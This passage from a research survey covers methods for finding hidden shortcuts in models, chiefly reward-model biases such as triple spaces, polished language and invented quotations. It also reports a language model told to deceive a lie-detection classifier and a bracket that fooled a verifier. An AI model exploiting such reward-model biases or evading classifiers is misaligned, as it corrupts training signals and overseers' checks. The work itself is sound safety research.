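These rules can replace the group labels that most repair methods require. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain BERT's last layer, raising its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with labels made by hand. A simpler search for single words found only insults and none of the eight identities. It reached 68.2% with the same statistical checks and repair method, but with a different repair method, the simpler search did better.

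The researchers also looked for patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected responses. In different parts of the data, length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlated with preference. But the researchers did not test whether any model relied on these patterns, and refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules survived. The researchers could not tell whether that part contained no patterns or their rules could not express them. The method cannot find shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style, so it would probably miss one based on a formal tone.

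### Starting from the target's behaviour

Both methods begin by guessing from the inputs, while other methods first observe how the target behaves. Much of this work concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A shortcut in a reward model can spread to every model trained on its scores.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer sees both responses and knows which one scored higher. It might suggest, for example, that the reward model prefers polished language. Another model then makes the language of the lower-scoring response more polished and that of the higher-scoring response less polished. If the explanation is right, the first response's score should rise and the second's should fall. The explainer is then trained further to imitate explanations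 that pass both tests and avoid those that fail either one.

The table shows how often explanations passed both tests for each of three reward models. The explainer is Qwen3-4B, a small model first trained on explanations written by GPT-4o.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
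| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the target improved the explanations without any opponent, but more than half still failed at least one of the tests.

From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral, He and colleagues identified six possible shortcuts: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, going beyond the question, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of polished language changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The explainer's training data helped, because it included two datasets built to cover known weaknesses of reward models.

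The researchers also used the six shortcuts to retrain RM-Mistral. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the shortcuts accounts for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement.

### Three spaces between words

The most surprising discovery came from a search that revised its guesses. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model sets of responses with their scores and asked it which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. They did not tell the model they were looking for biases, because it might then have listed ones it had read about.

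The search tests each suggested feature on pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature. It keeps the features that come closest to raising the reward model's score while making the response worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then writes variations on those features, and the search tests the variations too.

On questions about politics, the search began with spelling errors because one sampled response happened to contain a typo. The table shows how the idea developed. A positive score change means that the reward model scored responses higher when they had the feature, and the last column shows how often the judge preferred the response with it.

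| Feature | Change in reward score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward model's scores, so a search that tested only its original list would have rejected spelling errors and stopped. Further tests with edits by three models confirmed that triple spaces raised the scores. Quotations from officials about events that had never happened also raised them. Seventeen candidates reached the final test, and ten had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

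*Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives a better idea of how much such a search misses, although it concerns causes in data instead of shortcuts in models. The researchers planted 351 effects in 15 large tables, such as a rise in customer losses after a certain number of days without a purchase. They told their agent only which outcome to explain. After each discovery, the agent removed the part of the outcome it had already explained, so that strong effects would not hide weaker ones. It found 51% of the planted effects. Of the 172 it missed, it never picked out the right variable for 53, and for the other 119 it found the variable but misdescribed the effect or its size. Suggesting the right variable was easier than it would be with essays or X-rays, because every variable was already a column in the table.

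Other methods could supply leads for such a search. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two language models predict each word in a large collection of text, then groups the contexts where one does better. One such group contained "were" in phrases like "if you were". Nobody has to define the groups beforehand, but a difference in skill doesn't necessarily mean that either model is using a shortcut.

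Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, noticed that models influenced by a misleading cue sometimes reason towards the right answer and then abruptly switch to another. The researchers chose all the cues themselves, but an overseer could look for such switches without suspecting any particular cue.

### What was new?

The next table sorts the main findings of the four searches for shortcuts.

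| Search | Already known | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Gender; race or ethnicity; religion | Formal tone; English proficiency; Spanish ability |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Word overlap; negation; hypothesis length; identity words; response length; formatting; refusals | Interjections; frequent "you" |
| He and colleagues | Padding; assertive wording; repeating the user's details | Polished language; going beyond the question; precise uncertainty |
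| Wang and colleagues | Invented details | Triple spaces; claims to learn from conversations |

This gives 14 known features and 10 apparently new ones, but the sorting is rough. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists length, flattery and overconfidence among the known problems with reward models, so padding and assertive wording clearly belong in the middle column. Repeating the user's details resembles flattery. Response length, formatting and refusals are only correlations in the data, since nobody tested a model for them.

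Few of the ten new features meet the strict definition of an unanticipated shortcut. English proficiency, like Spanish ability, belongs to the well-studied category of language, and a claim to learn from conversations is a kind of invented detail. The strongest cases are formal tone and triple spaces, which no instruction mentioned and counterfactual tests confirmed. Two of the searches separately found a preference for formal language, one in loan decisions and one in a reward model.

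These are still better examples of unanticipated shortcuts than any the adversarial games have produced. Debates and critics exposed unforeseen errors in individual answers, and Petri's harmless whistleblowing cases came from seeds people had written. The closest comparable example is the single bracket that fooled a verifier, but it came from ordinary training rather than a game.

### What could an opponent add?

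A search without an opponent can also adapt to what it finds, as the discovery of triple spaces shows. Whether such a search counts as an adversarial game depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues' search keeps the features that best expose a disagreement between the reward model and the judge, which is close to rewarding it for finding faults. But no participant argues with another, and the reward model does not learn to resist. The explainer from He and colleagues is further from a game, because it earns credit for a correct explanation whether the preference is good or bad.

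Responding to the target's behaviour may matter more for a search than having an opponent. A proposer that sees only the inputs can suggest only shortcuts it already rates as plausible, and a critic that sees a single answer is limited in much the same way. A search that learns from the target's scores can follow leads that would have seemed pointless at first.

Both kinds of search also depend on where they start. Red-teamers begin with categories or seeds that people wrote. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) reports that the first candidate strongly shapes later ones in adversarial search, and that its researchers sometimes had a model write the first candidate to reduce their influence. Searches without an opponent also begin with human choices. Wang and colleagues wrote the 20 topics they used to test the reward model, and they found the triple spaces only because one response on one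 topic contained a typo.

An opponent might be more useful after the search has found a feature, when someone must decide whether it is a fault. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this decision to the user. One debater could argue that a bank has no reason to care about tone, and the other that careful writing indicates a careful borrower. A debater could also challenge the test by pointing out that the formal applicant mentioned a family. The researchers raised a similar objection to their own test of Spanish ability, and also tried French, German and Mandarin. French and German had weak effects, which suggested that the model was not simply rewarding a second language. An opponent with an incentive to find such objections might raise more of them, but nobody has measured this for shortcuts.

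No published experiment seems to have compared how many unanticipated shortcuts a search finds with and without an opponent, given the same target and budget. The closest evidence from debate is discouraging, since removing the debate from CoDaS changed little, as did removing the later speeches from the programming debates.

One experiment isolated the effect of an adversarial aim. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrote false statements for a lie-detection classifier. When the model was told to deceive the classifier, 53.8% of the lies passed as truthful at the first attempt, compared with 35.4% when it was told only to paraphrase them. The adversarial aim helped, but paraphrasing alone achieved about two-thirds as much. These rates measure only how often the verdict changed, and an attacker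 can change a verdict without anyone learning which feature the classifier relied on.
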